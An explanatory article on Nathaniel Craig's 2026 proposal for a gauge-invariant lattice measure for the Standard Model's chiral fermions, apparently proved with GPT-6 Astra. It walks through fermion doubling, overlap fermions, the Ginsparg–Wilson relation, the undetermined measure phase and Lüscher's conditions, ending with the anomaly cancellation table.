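# Nathaniel Craig's lattice measure for chiral fermions, made with GPT-6 Astra

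## What Craig posted and the physics behind it

Nathaniel Craig's lattice measure for chiral fermions is a rule for summing over the matter fields of the Standard Model, the theory of the known elementary particles, when a grid of points replaces continuous spacetime. Craig submitted the first version of the preprint, *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions*, on 6 October 2026. Its central result is that the Standard Model's matter fields have a well-defined integral on such a grid that keeps the theory's gauge symmetry exact and does not assume that the forces are weak. Craig calls the outcome a "candidate" definition of the Standard Model, since a grid theory still has to pass further physical tests, and defining the interacting theory in continuous spacetime remains an open problem.

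Craig heads the particle theorists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, where he also has a permanent position at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics. He is also a visiting scientist at OpenAI, whose model GPT-6 Astra took the lead on the detailed proof. On 15 November 2026 he described the work for general readers in *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*, the first guest post on OpenAI's science blog. Newsroom America's summary of the post, *Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model* (2026), reports that Craig thinks the result may answer a question open for more than fifty years. Edward Witten, a theoretical physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, also considers the problem difficult. In *A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions* (2026), he credits Craig with "several new ideas"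 and with a lattice version of chiral gauge theories general enough to include the Standard Model.

### Handedness and gauge symmetry

Fermions are the particles of matter, such as electrons, neutrinos and quarks, and each has a built-in angular momentum called spin. If a fermion has no mass, its spin points either along its direction of motion, which makes it right-handed, or against it, which makes it left-handed. No observer can overtake a massless particle and see it moving the other way, so the two kinds are separate objects. The electron, which has mass, consists of a left-handed field and a right-handed field coupled by a mass term. Physicists also call handedness chirality, and a fermion with only one handedness is a chiral fermion.

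The forces come from gauge fields. A quark field, for example, has three "colour" components at every point of spacetime, and the axes for those components can be chosen differently at each point. Comparing the quark field at two neighbouring points therefore requires the gauge field, which specifies how the two sets of axes line up. Gauge invariance is the requirement that no prediction depend on the choice of axes. For the strong force, a change of axes is a 3×3 matrix from the group SU(3). For the weak force it is a 2×2 matrix from SU(2), and for hypercharge, which combines with part of the weak force to give electromagnetism, it is a phase from U(1). SU(2) and SU(3) are called nonabelian because the product of two matrices generally depends on their order, while U(1) is abelian because the product of two phases does not.

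What makes the Standard Model hard to put on a grid is that the SU(2) matrices mix the left-handed electron with the left-handed neutrino and leave the right-handed electron alone. A theory whose left- and right-handed fermions respond differently to the gauge fields is a chiral gauge theory. The strong force taken by itself, whose theory is quantum chromodynamics or QCD, is different: gluons act on left- and right-handed quarks in the same way, and physicists call such a theory vector-like. In a vector-like theory a mass term is harmless, because the two fields that it joins rotate together under a change of axes. In the Standard Model a plain electron mass term would join a field that rotates under SU(2) to one that does not, and so it would break gauge invariance. (The Standard Model's electron gets its mass indirectly, through the Higgs field.)

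For bookkeeping, theorists rewrite each right-handed particle as a left-handed antiparticle, so that all the matter fields are left-handed. One generation of the Standard Model then has 15 components. Up and down quarks in three colours make six, their antiquarks make six more, and the electron, the neutrino and the positron are the other three. Craig's fermion fields have exactly these 15 components, plus spin, at each grid point.

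### The path integral and its measure

A classical field follows a single history. In quantum theory every possible history of the fields contributes, and a prediction is a weighted average over all of them. Richard Feynman's path integral is this sum over field configurations. Lattice theorists use its Euclidean form, in which time becomes imaginary and enters the equations like a fourth direction of space:

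Z = ∫ dA dψ dψ̄ e^(−S)

Here A stands for the gauge fields, ψ and ψ̄ for the fermion fields, and S for the action, a number the theory assigns to each configuration of the fields. After the change to imaginary time, the weights for the gauge fields are positive, as in the statistical physics of a gas or a magnet.

For any fixed gauge field, the fermion part of the sum can be calculated exactly. Fermion fields anticommute (swapping two of them changes the sign of their product), so the integral over ψ and ψ̄ equals the determinant of the Dirac operator, the matrix that governs how the fermions move through that gauge field. In QCD with massless quarks, this determinant is a left-handed factor times a right-handed one. The two are complex conjugates, so their phases cancel and the product is never negative. For a left-handed fermion without a right-handed partner, the determinant is only the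 left-handed factor, which is complex. Witten explains that any standard method gives its absolute value, but that its phase is "subtle".

The phase is part of the fermion measure, the rule behind the symbols dψ dψ̄, which must fix a phase for every gauge field. If choosing new axes changes the phase, gauge invariance fails. Physicists call this failure a gauge anomaly. In the Standard Model, the anomalies of the quarks and leptons cancel in continuous spacetime. This makes a gauge-invariant phase possible in principle but doesn't provide a formula for one on a grid.

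### Why perturbation theory is not enough

Most Standard Model predictions come from perturbation theory. A physicist starts with particles that do not interact, treats the interaction as a small correction, and adds further corrections in higher powers of a coupling g. This works extremely well for electromagnetism, where the calculated magnetism of the electron matches experiment to more than ten digits. A quantity is nonperturbative if it can be defined or calculated without such an expansion.

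The proton's mass is Craig's example of where the expansion is no guide. The three quarks that give a proton its charge have masses that add up to about one per cent of the proton's own. The rest comes from the motion and interactions of quarks and gluons inside it. Higher orders of perturbation theory would not help either. If the quarks had no mass at all, the proton's mass would depend on the strong coupling g, measured at some high energy μ, roughly as

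μ × e^(−8π²/(b g²)),

where b is a positive number, equal to 9 for three kinds of quark. Every derivative of this function vanishes at g = 0. Its expansion in powers of g is therefore zero plus zero plus zero, to any order, while the proton plainly has a mass.

The problem remains even when the coupling is weak. Some rare processes of the weak force, which change the total number of protons and neutrons, depend on their coupling in the same kind of way and also don't appear at any order of the series. Even an accurate approximation doesn't define the theory exactly. Freeman Dyson argued in 1952 that the series for electromagnetism must eventually diverge, however accurate its first few terms are. For the Standard Model as a whole, physicists have therefore had excellent approximations but no agreed statement of the exact theory they approximate.

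For the strong force alone, they do have such a statement in lattice QCD. At the energies of ordinary nuclei, according to the MIT Physics Annual (2021), lattice field theory is the only known approach whose accuracy researchers can improve systematically. Researchers have used it to calculate the proton's mass from first principles. CERN Courier's *How strong is the strong interaction?* (2026) reported in September that a lattice calculation had narrowed the uncertainty on the strong coupling to 0.5%.

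### Sites, links and plaquettes

Kenneth Wilson introduced lattice gauge theory in 1974. Spacetime becomes a four-dimensional grid of points, or sites, a distance a apart, where a is the lattice spacing. Fermion fields live on the sites. Gauge fields live on the links, the edges between neighbouring sites, and each link holds one matrix of the gauge group. In Craig's notation U(x,μ) is the matrix on the link that leaves site x in direction μ, and it carries a colour vector from the far end of the link back to x. New axes at every site, described by matrices g(x), change it to

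g(x) U(x,μ) g(x+μ̂)⁻¹,

where x+μ̂ is the neighbouring site. A single link therefore has no meaning independent of the axes.

A closed path does. The smallest closed path on the grid runs around one elementary square, and the product of the four link matrices along it is a plaquette:

U(p) = U(x,μ) U(x+μ̂,ν) U(x+ν̂,μ)⁻¹ U(x,ν)⁻¹

Under a change of axes, the matrices g cancel at three of the corners and remain only at x, so U(p) becomes g(x) U(p) g(x)⁻¹. This leaves the trace of the plaquette (the sum of its diagonal entries) unchanged. Wilson built the action of the gauge field from these traces, so gauge invariance is exact at any lattice spacing. When a plaquette equals the identity matrix, there is no field strength through that square. Craig's construction covers "admissible" gauge fields, those whose plaquettes all lie within a fixed small distance of the identity. The individual links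 need not be close to the identity.

On a finite grid, the path integral becomes an ordinary integral over a finite number of variables. A grid with 32 sites in each direction has about a million sites and four million links. An SU(3) matrix takes eight real numbers to specify, so the gauge field has about 33 million variables. No one can do that integral exactly, but a computer can sample it by drawing gauge fields at random with probabilities proportional to their weights. This works in QCD because the weights are positive or physicists can arrange for them to be. To recover continuous spacetime, physicists repeat the calculation at smaller spacings and extrapolate to zero spacing.

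### Fermion doubling

Fermions are hard to put on a lattice, unlike gauge fields, and the difficulty already appears for a free fermion in one dimension.

The equation for a fermion contains a first derivative. On a grid with spacing a, the natural substitute is the symmetric difference, [ψ(x+a) − ψ(x−a)]/2a. The derivative multiplies a wave e^(ipx) with momentum p by ip, while the symmetric difference multiplies it by i sin(ap)/a. The two factors nearly agree when p is small compared with 1/a, because sin(ap) is then close to ap. But waves with momenta p and p + 2π/a take identical values at every grid site, so the distinct momenta run from −π/a to π/a, and the two ends of this range are the same point. Within this range, sin(ap) vanishes at both p = 0 and p = π/a.

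Each zero of the Dirac operator corresponds to a massless particle. The zero at p = 0 is the intended fermion. The one at p = π/a is a second fermion, a "doubler", whose wave flips sign from each site to the next. It remains as the grid gets finer, because at p = π/a + k, for small k, the function is close to −k, so the doubler moves like any other massless particle.

In four dimensions, each of the four momentum components can independently be at 0 or π/a, which gives 2⁴ = 16 species instead of one. The minus sign in −k also changes the handedness of some species. Reversing the sign of one momentum component turns a left-handed fermion into a right-handed one, and reversing two restores it. Of the 16 species, 1 has no reversed component, 4 have one, 6 have two, 4 have three and 1 has all four. A single left-handed fermion therefore becomes 1 + 6 + 1 = 8 left-handed species and 4 + 4 = 8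 right-handed ones. All 16 carry the same gauge charges, and interactions can turn one into another. A lattice theory of left-handed fermions that feel the weak force therefore also contains right-handed fermions that feel it equally, which do not exist in nature.

Wilson found a remedy that works for QCD by adding to the Dirac operator a term proportional to (1 − cos ap)/a for each direction. The term vanishes at p = 0 and equals 2/a at p = π/a, so the wanted fermion stays light while each doubler gets a mass of at least 2/a. As the spacing shrinks, that mass grows without limit and the doublers drop out. But Wilson's term is a mass term, which joins left-handed fields to right-handed ones. In QCD this breaks only a global symmetry of the quarks, which returns in the continuum limit with suitable tuning. In the Standard Model it would break the SU(2) gauge symmetry, for the same reason that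 a plain electron mass would. This is why decades of success with the strong force did not extend to the full theory.

### The Nielsen–Ninomiya theorem

One might suspect the symmetric difference and look for a better one. In 1981 Holger Bech Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved that the search has no solution under quite general conditions. Their original theorem concerns a lattice in space with continuous time. They assumed that

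- the theory looks the same from every site (translation invariance);
- the coupling between two sites falls off fast enough with distance that its form as a function of momentum is smooth (locality);
- the Hamiltonian, the operator for the energy, is Hermitian, so that energies are real numbers;
- the fermion fields enter the Hamiltonian only in pairs, one field times one conjugate field;
- the fermions' charges are exactly conserved, come in discrete units, and are sums of contributions from small regions of the lattice.

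So each set of charges has equal numbers of left-handed and right-handed fermions. The Standard Model violates this equality because its left-handed electron has no right-handed counterpart with the same weak charge.

In one dimension, momentum runs around a circle because the ends of its range coincide. A continuous function on a circle that crosses zero going up must cross it again going down, and the downward crossing is a particle of the opposite kind. The sine curve is the simplest example. For a four-dimensional Euclidean lattice, the circle becomes a four-dimensional torus, and the Poincaré–Hopf theorem gives the corresponding result. It assigns +1 or −1 to each zero of a smooth vector field, and the shape of the space fixes their total, which is zero for a torus. The naive lattice fermion, for example, reaches that total with eight left-handed and eight right-handed species.

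Any lattice theory without doublers must break at least one of the theorem's assumptions, and some ways of doing so cause other problems. A one-sided difference, [ψ(x+a) − ψ(x)]/a, has a single zero, but it is not Hermitian in the required sense and leads to trouble once interactions are present. A function that follows p exactly and then jumps at the edge of the range also has a single zero, but the jump couples sites that are far apart. Craig builds on the overlap fermions of Rajamani Narayanan and Herbert Neuberger, which change the definition of handedness so that it depends on the gauge field, while keeping distant sites effectively uncoupled. Overlap fermions make it possible to keep only the left-handed fermions, but they leave the phase of the fermion measure undetermined. For the full Standard Model, that phase remained an open problem for more than 25 years, according to Newsroom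 America.

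## Overlap fermions and the undetermined phase of their measure

### From Wilson's operator to the overlap operator

Narayanan and Neuberger built the overlap operator out of Wilson's, whose mass term removes the doublers but mixes left- and right-handed fields.

A fermion field has four spin components at each grid point, and the Dirac operator D acts on them through four 4×4 matrices γ₁, …, γ₄, one for each direction of spacetime. Each matrix squares to the identity, and any two different ones anticommute. Their product γ₅ = γ₁γ₂γ₃γ₄ also squares to the identity, so its eigenvalues are +1, for right-handed fields, and −1, for left-handed ones. In continuous spacetime the massless Dirac operator satisfies γ₅D + Dγ₅ = 0, which means that left- and right-handed fermions move independently.

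For a free fermion with momentum p, Wilson's operator is

D_W(p) = (i/a) Σ_μ γ_μ sin(ap_μ) + (1/a) Σ_μ [1 − cos(ap_μ)].

The sines come from the symmetric difference and the cosines from Wilson's mass term, which commutes with γ₅ and so spoils the condition γ₅D + Dγ₅ = 0. The next step is to form the Hermitian matrix

H = γ₅(aD_W − 1)

and to replace each of its eigenvalues by its sign. The result, sign H = H/√(H²), has the same eigenvectors as H, but every positive eigenvalue has become +1 and every negative one −1. The overlap operator is then

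D = (1 + γ₅ sign H)/a.

Neuberger introduced this form of the operator in 1997, in *Exactly massless quarks on the lattice*.

A free fermion illustrates the effect of taking the sign of H. At p = 0 all the sines and brackets vanish, so D_W = 0 and H = −γ₅. The sign of −γ₅ is −γ₅, hence γ₅ sign H = −1 and D = 0, and the wanted fermion is massless. At p = (π/a, 0, 0, 0), where the naive operator has a doubler, the sine vanishes again but the bracket equals 2, so aD_W = 2, H = γ₅ and D = 2/a. For doublers with two, three or four momentum components at π/a, aD_W is 4, 6 or 8 and H is 3γ₅, 5γ₅ or 7γ₅. The sign of each is γ₅, so all 15 doublers have D = 2/a. In effect, the "−1" in H sets a threshold at these momenta, where D is 0 if aD_W is below 1 and 2/a if it is above 1.

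Between these points the operator behaves as it should. For small p it reduces to i Σ γ_μp_μ, the Dirac operator of continuous spacetime. For momentum along a single axis, H² happens to equal 1 exactly, so that sign H = H and

aD = iγ₁ sin(ap) + 1 − cos(ap).

Its eigenvalues are 1 − cos(ap) ± i sin(ap). As p grows from 0 to π/a, they move from the massless point 0 to the heavy point 2 along the upper and lower halves of a circle in the complex plane with centre 1 and radius 1. DeGrand (2025), in *The Ginsparg-Wilson relation and overlap fermions*, derives this circle from the algebra of D alone, so the eigenvalues of aD stay on it even when gauge fields are present.

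### An exact chiral symmetry on the lattice

The only property of sign H that this algebra needs is that it squares to the identity. Multiplying out the definition of D then gives

γ₅D + Dγ₅ = aDγ₅D,

the Ginsparg–Wilson relation. Paul Ginsparg and Kenneth Wilson had found it in 1982 by asking what remains of chiral symmetry after one averages a continuum theory over blocks of space. The right-hand side carries a factor a and disappears in the continuum limit. Even at finite a the damage is slight: multiplying by D⁻¹ on both sides turns the relation into γ₅D⁻¹ + D⁻¹γ₅ = aγ₅. Since D⁻¹ describes how a fermion travels from one site to another, and aγ₅ connects a site only to itself, the usual chirality condition fails only at zero distance.

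But the relation does not guarantee a sensible fermion, because D = 0 also satisfies it. Misumi (2026), in *Lattice fermion formulation via Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, trained a neural network to satisfy the relation for free fermions and had to add separate penalties to keep the physical fermion massless, the doublers heavy and the couplings short-ranged. With these penalties, the network reproduced the overlap operator to high accuracy.

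For 16 years the relation looked like an approximate substitute for chiral symmetry. In 1998 the lattice theorist Martin Lüscher, in *Exact chiral symmetry on the lattice and the Ginsparg-Wilson relation*, proved that it implies an exact one. The form that Craig uses has a modified chirality operator,

γ̂₅ = γ₅(1 − aD) = −sign H,

which is Hermitian and squares to the identity, just as γ₅ does. Rotate the fermion field with γ̂₅ and the antifermion field with the ordinary γ₅:

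δψ = iα γ̂₅ψ,  δψ̄ = iα ψ̄γ₅.

In the Euclidean path integral, ψ and ψ̄ are independent variables, so ψ can rotate with γ̂₅ and ψ̄ with γ₅. The action ψ̄Dψ then changes by iα ψ̄(γ₅D + Dγ̂₅)ψ. Substituting γ̂₅ = γ₅(1 − aD) turns the bracket into γ₅D + Dγ₅ − aDγ₅D, which is zero by the Ginsparg–Wilson relation, so the symmetry is exact at any lattice spacing.

This does not contradict the Nielsen–Ninomiya theorem. In Lüscher's version of the theorem, no local operator for a free Euclidean fermion can both avoid doublers and anticommute with γ₅. The overlap operator is local and has no doublers, but it does not anticommute with γ₅. At p = 0, γ̂₅ equals γ₅, but at each momentum where a doubler would otherwise appear, aD = 2 and γ̂₅ equals −γ₅. The definition of "left-handed" therefore changes gradually into its opposite across the range of momenta, whereas the theorem assumes that chirality is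 defined the same way at every momentum.

Since γ̂₅ has only the eigenvalues +1 and −1, it splits the fermion fields cleanly in two. The chiral projectors

P̂₋ = (1 − γ̂₅)/2 = (1 + sign H)/2 and P₊ = (1 + γ₅)/2

select the left-handed part of the theory through the conditions P̂₋ψ = ψ and ψ̄P₊ = ψ̄. (The plus sign in P₊ is right for the antifermions, because each γ_μ in the action reverses the eigenvalue of γ₅.) In terms of H, the rule for fermions is simple: keep the eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues and discard the rest. The two conditions fit together because DP̂₋ = P₊D, so D takes an allowed fermion field to a field of the kind that the allowed antifermions pair with. At the classical level, this is a lattice theory of left-handed fermions without doublers.

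### Gauge fields and the gap in H

To couple the fermions to gauge fields, replace the plain shift from one site to the next by a shift that also lines up the axes:

(T_μψ)(x) = R(U(x,μ)) ψ(x+μ̂).

Here R(U) is the matrix by which a link acts on the 15 fermion components. Wilson's operator becomes

D_W[U] = (1/2a) Σ_μ [γ_μ(T_μ − T_μ†) + 2 − T_μ − T_μ†],

and H, D, γ̂₅ and P̂₋ follow by the same formulas. All of them now depend on U, while P₊ does not.

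The weak point of D is its dependence on the sign of H. If an eigenvalue of H passes through zero as the links change, its sign jumps, D jumps with it, and a state enters or leaves the space of allowed fermions. An eigenvalue close to zero also threatens locality, the requirement that distant sites hardly affect each other. In *Locality properties of Neuberger's lattice Dirac operator*, Hernández, Jansen and Lüscher expanded 1/√(H²) in polynomials in H². Because H couples only neighbouring sites, a polynomial of degree k reaches at most 2k links. If the eigenvalues of H² stay above a positive number, the terms shrink by at least a fixed factor from one degree to the next, and the coupling between two sites falls exponentially with their distance. As the lowest eigenvalue approaches zero, that factor approaches 1 and the bound becomes useless. They also proved that D stays local when a single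 isolated eigenvalue is near zero, but D still jumps if that eigenvalue crosses zero.

Admissibility removes both problems, and the reason lies in the shifts. T_μT_ν and T_νT_μ carry a fermion to the same site along opposite sides of an elementary square, so their difference measures how far the plaquette is from the identity. Neuberger, in *Bounds on the Wilson Dirac Operator*, worked out the consequence. If all shifts commute, H² is at least 1, as for a free fermion. If every plaquette lies within a distance η of the identity, then

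H² ≥ 1 − 6(2 + √2)η ≈ 1 − 20.5η,

where the 6 counts the planes of a four-dimensional grid. Any η below about 0.048 therefore keeps the eigenvalues of H away from zero, on a lattice of any size. (The earlier bound of Hernández and colleagues, 1 − 30η, requires η below 1/30.) These numbers refer to plaquettes as the fermions feel them. Craig first builds the measure for SU(5), a group of 5×5 matrices into which the Standard Model's gauge groups fit, and puts the limit on the 5×5 plaquettes; the distance from the identity can at most double when they act on the 15 components.

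This restriction is strong by the standards of lattice QCD. Hernández and colleagues found that typical gauge fields in simulations of the strong force have plaquettes too far from the identity for their proof of locality to apply, though the overlap operator was still exponentially local in the cases they tested numerically. The restriction is less of a problem for defining a theory. Lüscher's *Abelian chiral gauge theories on the lattice with exact gauge invariance* enforces it for U(1) with a gauge action that rises to infinity as the field strength through a plaquette approaches a limit ε, so inadmissible fields have weight zero. In physical units the limit is ε/a², which grows without bound as the lattice spacing a shrinks. Lüscher expects such an action to have the same continuum limit as Wilson's at weak coupling.

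Some gauge fields have to go in any case. When D has eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero (zero modes), the numbers of allowed fermion and antifermion states, N and N̄, can differ:

N − N̄ = n₋ − n₊,

where n₋ and n₊ count the left- and right-handed zero modes. The surplus states make possible the weak-force processes that change the total number of protons and neutrons. But N is a whole number and cannot change smoothly, while the space of all lattice gauge fields is connected. As Neuberger, in *Mathematical aspects of chiral gauge theories on the lattice*, points out, one must therefore cut some fields out, which leaves separate pieces with a fixed N on each. The gap in H does this without excluding zero modes of D, since the circle of eigenvalues of D still passes through zero.

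### Why the phase is free

Within one of these pieces everything varies smoothly, yet the fermion integral still lacks a definition. To integrate over the allowed fields, choose perpendicular unit vectors v₁(U), …, v_N(U) that span the allowed subspace, and expand

ψ = Σ_k v_k(U) c_k,  ψ̄ = Σ_l c̄_l v̄_l.

The coefficients c_k and c̄_l are anticommuting numbers, and the natural measure is the product of all the dc_k and dc̄_l. The antifermion vectors v̄_l can be the same for every gauge field U because P₊ does not depend on U, but the vectors v_k(U) must change with U because the subspace they span does.

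Someone else may choose other unit vectors for the same subspace. The new coefficients are c̃ = Qc for some unitary matrix Q, and the product of differentials changes to

∏ dc̃_k = (det Q)⁻¹ ∏ dc_k.

The determinant of a unitary matrix is a phase. With a single state, for instance, Q is just e^(iα), and dc̃ = e^(−iα) dc. (The inverse appears because integrals over anticommuting variables obey ∫dc c = 1, so dc must scale oppositely to c.) Craig makes the freedom explicit by writing the measure as

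D[ψ] D[ψ̄] = e^(iφ_v(U)) ∏ dc_k ∏ dc̄_l,

where the angle φ_v(U) depends on the basis and compensates for any change in it. When N = N̄, the integral over the fermions is

Z_F(U) = e^(iφ_v(U)) det M(U),

where M holds the matrix elements of D between the two bases. For overlap fermions M is, up to a constant factor, the table of inner products between the vectors v̄_l and v_k, as a formula in *Analytic progress on exact lattice chiral symmetry* makes plain. These are the overlaps after which the construction takes its name.

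This difficulty does not arise in QCD, because the full Dirac operator maps the space of fermion fields to itself. A change of basis turns its matrix M into QMQ⁻¹, which has the same determinant. The left-handed operator maps one space to a different one, so the basis of either space can be changed alone, and this multiplies det M by a phase.

A change of basis only multiplies the antisymmetric product of the basis vectors, v₁ ∧ v₂ ∧ … ∧ v_N, by a determinant. The multiples of this product form a one-dimensional complex space, the determinant line, whose elements of length 1 form a circle. With the fixed antifermion factor included, a fermion measure is a choice of one point on that circle for every gauge field U.

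At a single U, the choice of phase has no physical effect, because a common phase cancels from every average over the fermions. But the full path integral sums Z_F(U) over all gauge fields, so the relative phases matter. Two fields with equal weights reinforce each other if their phases agree and cancel if their phases are opposite. The choice must also respect gauge symmetry. A gauge transformation g turns U into U^g and maps the allowed subspace of U onto that of U^g, so the measure chosen at U^g must be the one obtained by transforming the measure at U. Setting φ_v(U) = 0 everywhere does not fix the phase, because the measure then depends on the choice of basis v_k(U).

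### Carrying a subspace around a loop

Perhaps one could fix the phase at one gauge field and carry it smoothly to all the others. A 2×2 matrix is enough to show what goes wrong. Let

h(t) = ( cos θ  e^(−it) sin θ ; e^(it) sin θ  −cos θ ),

with the two rows separated by the semicolon. It has eigenvalues +1 and −1, and one can picture it as an arrow tilted from the vertical by θ and pointing in the compass direction t. Let h play the part of H and t label a loop of gauge fields, which closes when t reaches 2π. The "allowed subspace" is then one-dimensional, spanned by the positive eigenvector

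v(t) = ( cos(θ/2), e^(it) sin(θ/2) ).

The natural way to carry a vector along is to let it change only as much as it must to remain in the moving subspace, so that its derivative has no component within the subspace. Write the transported vector as w(t) = e^(iα(t)) v(t). The inner product of v with dv/dt is i sin²(θ/2), so the rule requires dα/dt = −sin²(θ/2). After one circuit the vector comes back multiplied by

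e^(−2πi sin²(θ/2)).

For a tilt of 60 degrees, sin²(θ/2) is 1/4 and the factor is −i. The matrix and the subspace have returned to their starting points, but the vector in the subspace has not. Two paths from one gauge field to another can therefore give different phases, so transport alone does not define a measure.

With more than one allowed state, the basis returns multiplied by a unitary matrix, and the measure responds only to its determinant. Suppose that a second state goes round the same circle in the opposite direction. It returns with a factor +i, the determinant is (−i)(+i) = 1, and the pair leaves no phase at all. For a general loop U_t of gauge fields, Craig writes P_t for the projector P̂₋ at U_t and solves the equation

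dK_t/dt = [dP_t/dt, P_t] K_t,  K₀ = 1.

The unitary matrix K_t carries the initial subspace to the subspace at t by the rule just described. When the subspace returns to its starting point at t = 1, the phase is det(1 − P₀ + P₀K₁).

The factor in the 2×2 example is Berry's phase, and its size is half the solid angle that the arrow sweeps out. It also arises in real lattice theories. In *Geometrical aspects of chiral anomalies in the overlap*, Neuberger considered U(1) fields in two dimensions that take the same value on every link in a given direction. Such a field shifts every momentum by a constant, so H splits into separate 2×2 blocks, one for each momentum. The distinct constant fields form a torus. Over this torus, the arrows of all the blocks together cover the sphere once for a fermion of charge 1, so the total phase is 2π, half the full solid angle of 4π. For charge q the total is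 2πq², with the opposite sign for the opposite handedness.

Because that total is not zero, the fermion by itself has no smooth gauge-invariant measure. A smooth choice of phase over the whole torus would force the total to be zero. Small changes to H cannot change the total, because it is always a whole multiple of 2π. The total does vanish if the sum of the squared charges is the same for the left-handed and right-handed fermions, which is the condition for the gauge anomaly to cancel in two dimensions.

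### The measure term and the measure current

A phase that depends on the basis is awkward to work with. Lüscher, in *Weyl fermions on the lattice and the non-abelian gauge anomaly*, instead describes how the measure responds when the gauge field changes slightly. Change each link by

δU(x,μ) = η_μ(x) U(x,μ),  η_μ(x) = Σ_a η_μ^a(x) T^a,

where the matrices T^a are the independent directions in which a group element can move; SU(5) has 24 of them. In Craig's notation the measure term is

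𝔏_η = i Σ_k (v_k, δ_η v_k) − δ_η φ_v.

The sum describes how the basis vectors rotate within their subspace, and the last term is the change in the explicit phase. Both depend on the basis, but their changes cancel when the basis changes, so the real number 𝔏_η is a property of the measure.

In the 2×2 example with φ_v = 0, the measure term is −sin²(θ/2) per unit of t. At a tilt of 60 degrees, it adds up to −π/2 around the loop, which gives the phase found by transport, e^(−iπ/2) = −i. Another choice of φ_v would give the same phase, because φ_v can change only by a multiple of 2π around the loop if the measure is to match at the start and end. Lüscher proved in general that every smooth measure accumulates the same phase around a given closed loop.

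Because 𝔏_η is linear in the changes to the links, one can write it as a sum over them:

𝔏_η = Σ_x Σ_μ Σ_a η_μ^a(x) j_μ^a(x; U).

The coefficients j_μ^a(x; U) are the measure current. Each one gives the response of the measure to moving a single link in a single direction. When D is invertible, the current enters the fermion integral through

δ_η log Z_F = Tr{(δ_η D) P̂₋ D⁻¹ P₊} − i𝔏_η.

The trace is the expected response to the change in D, and the measure contributes the remaining term. Since 𝔏_η is real, it affects only the phase of Z_F. The definitions of 𝔏_η and the current do not involve D⁻¹, so they also hold for gauge fields where D has zero modes. Lüscher treats the current, rather than the basis, as the fundamental object because a current that meets suitable conditions determines the measure up to one constant phase on each connected piece of the space of admissible fields.

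## Lüscher's conditions and his solution for abelian theories

A current that comes from an acceptable fermion measure must vary smoothly with the links and depend almost entirely on nearby ones. It must rotate with the axes, and its divergence must equal the gauge anomaly of the lattice fermions. The phase it produces around every closed loop of gauge fields must match the one given by the chiral projector. Lüscher found such a current for U(1) theories in 1998, but his method does not carry over to the weak and strong forces.

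### What each condition protects

Smoothness and locality matter because the current enters the field equations. In a path integral, these equations come from shifting an integration variable, here a link, and requiring that the total stay the same. For any product 𝒪 of links, Lüscher obtains

⟨(δ_η S_G + Σ ψ̄ δ_ηD ψ + i𝔏_η) 𝒪⟩ = ⟨δ_η 𝒪⟩,

where S_G is the action of the gauge field. The derivation differentiates the fermion integral with respect to the links, so it breaks down if the phase jumps anywhere among the admissible fields. The equation also puts the measure current beside the force that the fermions exert on a link. If the current on one link depended strongly on links far away, the theory would contain action at a distance, and physicists could no longer expect the details of the grid to drop out in the continuum limit.

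The current cannot be strictly local, because any operator that obeys the Ginsparg–Wilson relation couples sites at arbitrarily large distances. Craig therefore requires the current's response to a link at distance d to be at most C e^(−λd), with the same C and λ for every lattice size. The range 1/λ is a fixed number of lattice spacings, so it shrinks to zero in physical units as the lattice gets finer.

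The gauge conditions keep the choice of axes out of the physics. Without them the fermion integral would depend on the matrices g(x), which would then act as extra fields coupled to the fermions. Under a small change of axes ω(x), with the lattice spacing set to 1, the fermion integral changes by

δ log Z_F = i Σ_x Σ_a ω^a(x) {𝒜^a(x) − (∇*·j)^a(x)},

𝒜^a(x) = (i/2) tr{γ₅ R(T^a) D(x,x)}.

Here D(x,x) is the part of the overlap operator that connects a site to itself. The covariant divergence ∇*·j is the current on the four forward links that start at x minus the current on the four that end there, with every term expressed in the axes at x. The quantity 𝒜 is the lattice gauge anomaly, the contribution of the fermion operator. Gauge invariance requires ∇*·j = 𝒜 at every site.

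Integrability makes the fermion integral a function of the gauge field at all. The current builds up a phase W = exp(i∮𝔏) around a closed loop, and this must equal det(1 − P₀ + P₀K₁), the phase from carrying the allowed subspace around the same loop. If the two differed, the fermion integral at one gauge field would take several values, depending on the route by which one reached it. For very small loops the condition becomes

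δ_η𝔏_ζ − δ_ζ𝔏_η + 𝔏_[η,ζ] = i Tr{P̂₋[δ_ηP̂₋, δ_ζP̂₋]}.

The right-hand side is the projector curvature, a phase per unit area in the space of gauge fields. If the curvatures match, the phases also match around any loop that can shrink to a point without leaving the admissible fields. Loops that cannot shrink this way need a separate check, and a phase mismatch around such a loop is a global anomaly.

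Given a current that satisfies all these conditions, Lüscher constructs the measure explicitly. He chooses a gauge field U₀ and a basis of allowed states there. For any other field U in the same connected piece, he uses K to carry the basis along a path from U₀ to U, then multiplies one of the basis vectors by W⁻¹. Any two such paths form a closed loop, around which W⁻¹ exactly cancels the phase from K, so the measure at U does not depend on the path.

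### The gauge anomaly and its cancellation

Whether such a current exists depends first on the charges of the fermions. For smooth gauge fields and a small lattice spacing, Lüscher finds that the anomaly approaches

𝒜^a = −(1/128π²) d^{abc} ε_{μνρσ} F^b_{μν} F^c_{ρσ},

d^{abc} = 2i tr(t_a t_b t_c + t_a t_c t_b),

with a sum over repeated indices. Here t_a is short for R(T^a), the matrix by which the direction T^a acts on the fermions, F is the field strength and ε is the totally antisymmetric symbol. In a U(1) theory, d is simply 4Σe³, where e runs over the charges of the left-handed fermions, and the product of the two field strengths is proportional to E·B. So the trouble arises where an electric field has a component along a magnetic field. Each fermion contributes the cube of its charge because its response to a change of axes brings one factor of e and each F brings another.

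No local measure can absorb this term. Near the continuum, the current would have to be a polynomial in the gauge potential and its derivatives whose divergence is the product of the two field strengths. Such polynomials exist, but Lüscher points out that none is gauge-covariant. The coefficients d^{abc} must therefore vanish.

In the Standard Model they do. The table covers one generation, with every field written as left-handed and hypercharge in units of 1/6 so that all charges are whole numbers.

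| Fields | Components | Charge | Components × charge³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up antiquarks | 3 | −4 | −192 |
| Up and down quarks | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Positron | 1 | 6 | 216 |
| Down antiquarks | 3 | 2 | 24 |
| Electron and neutrino | 2 | −3 | −54 |
| Total | 15 | | 0 |

The quarks and antiquarks alone give −162, and the electron, neutrino and positron give +162. Neither group would be consistent without the other.

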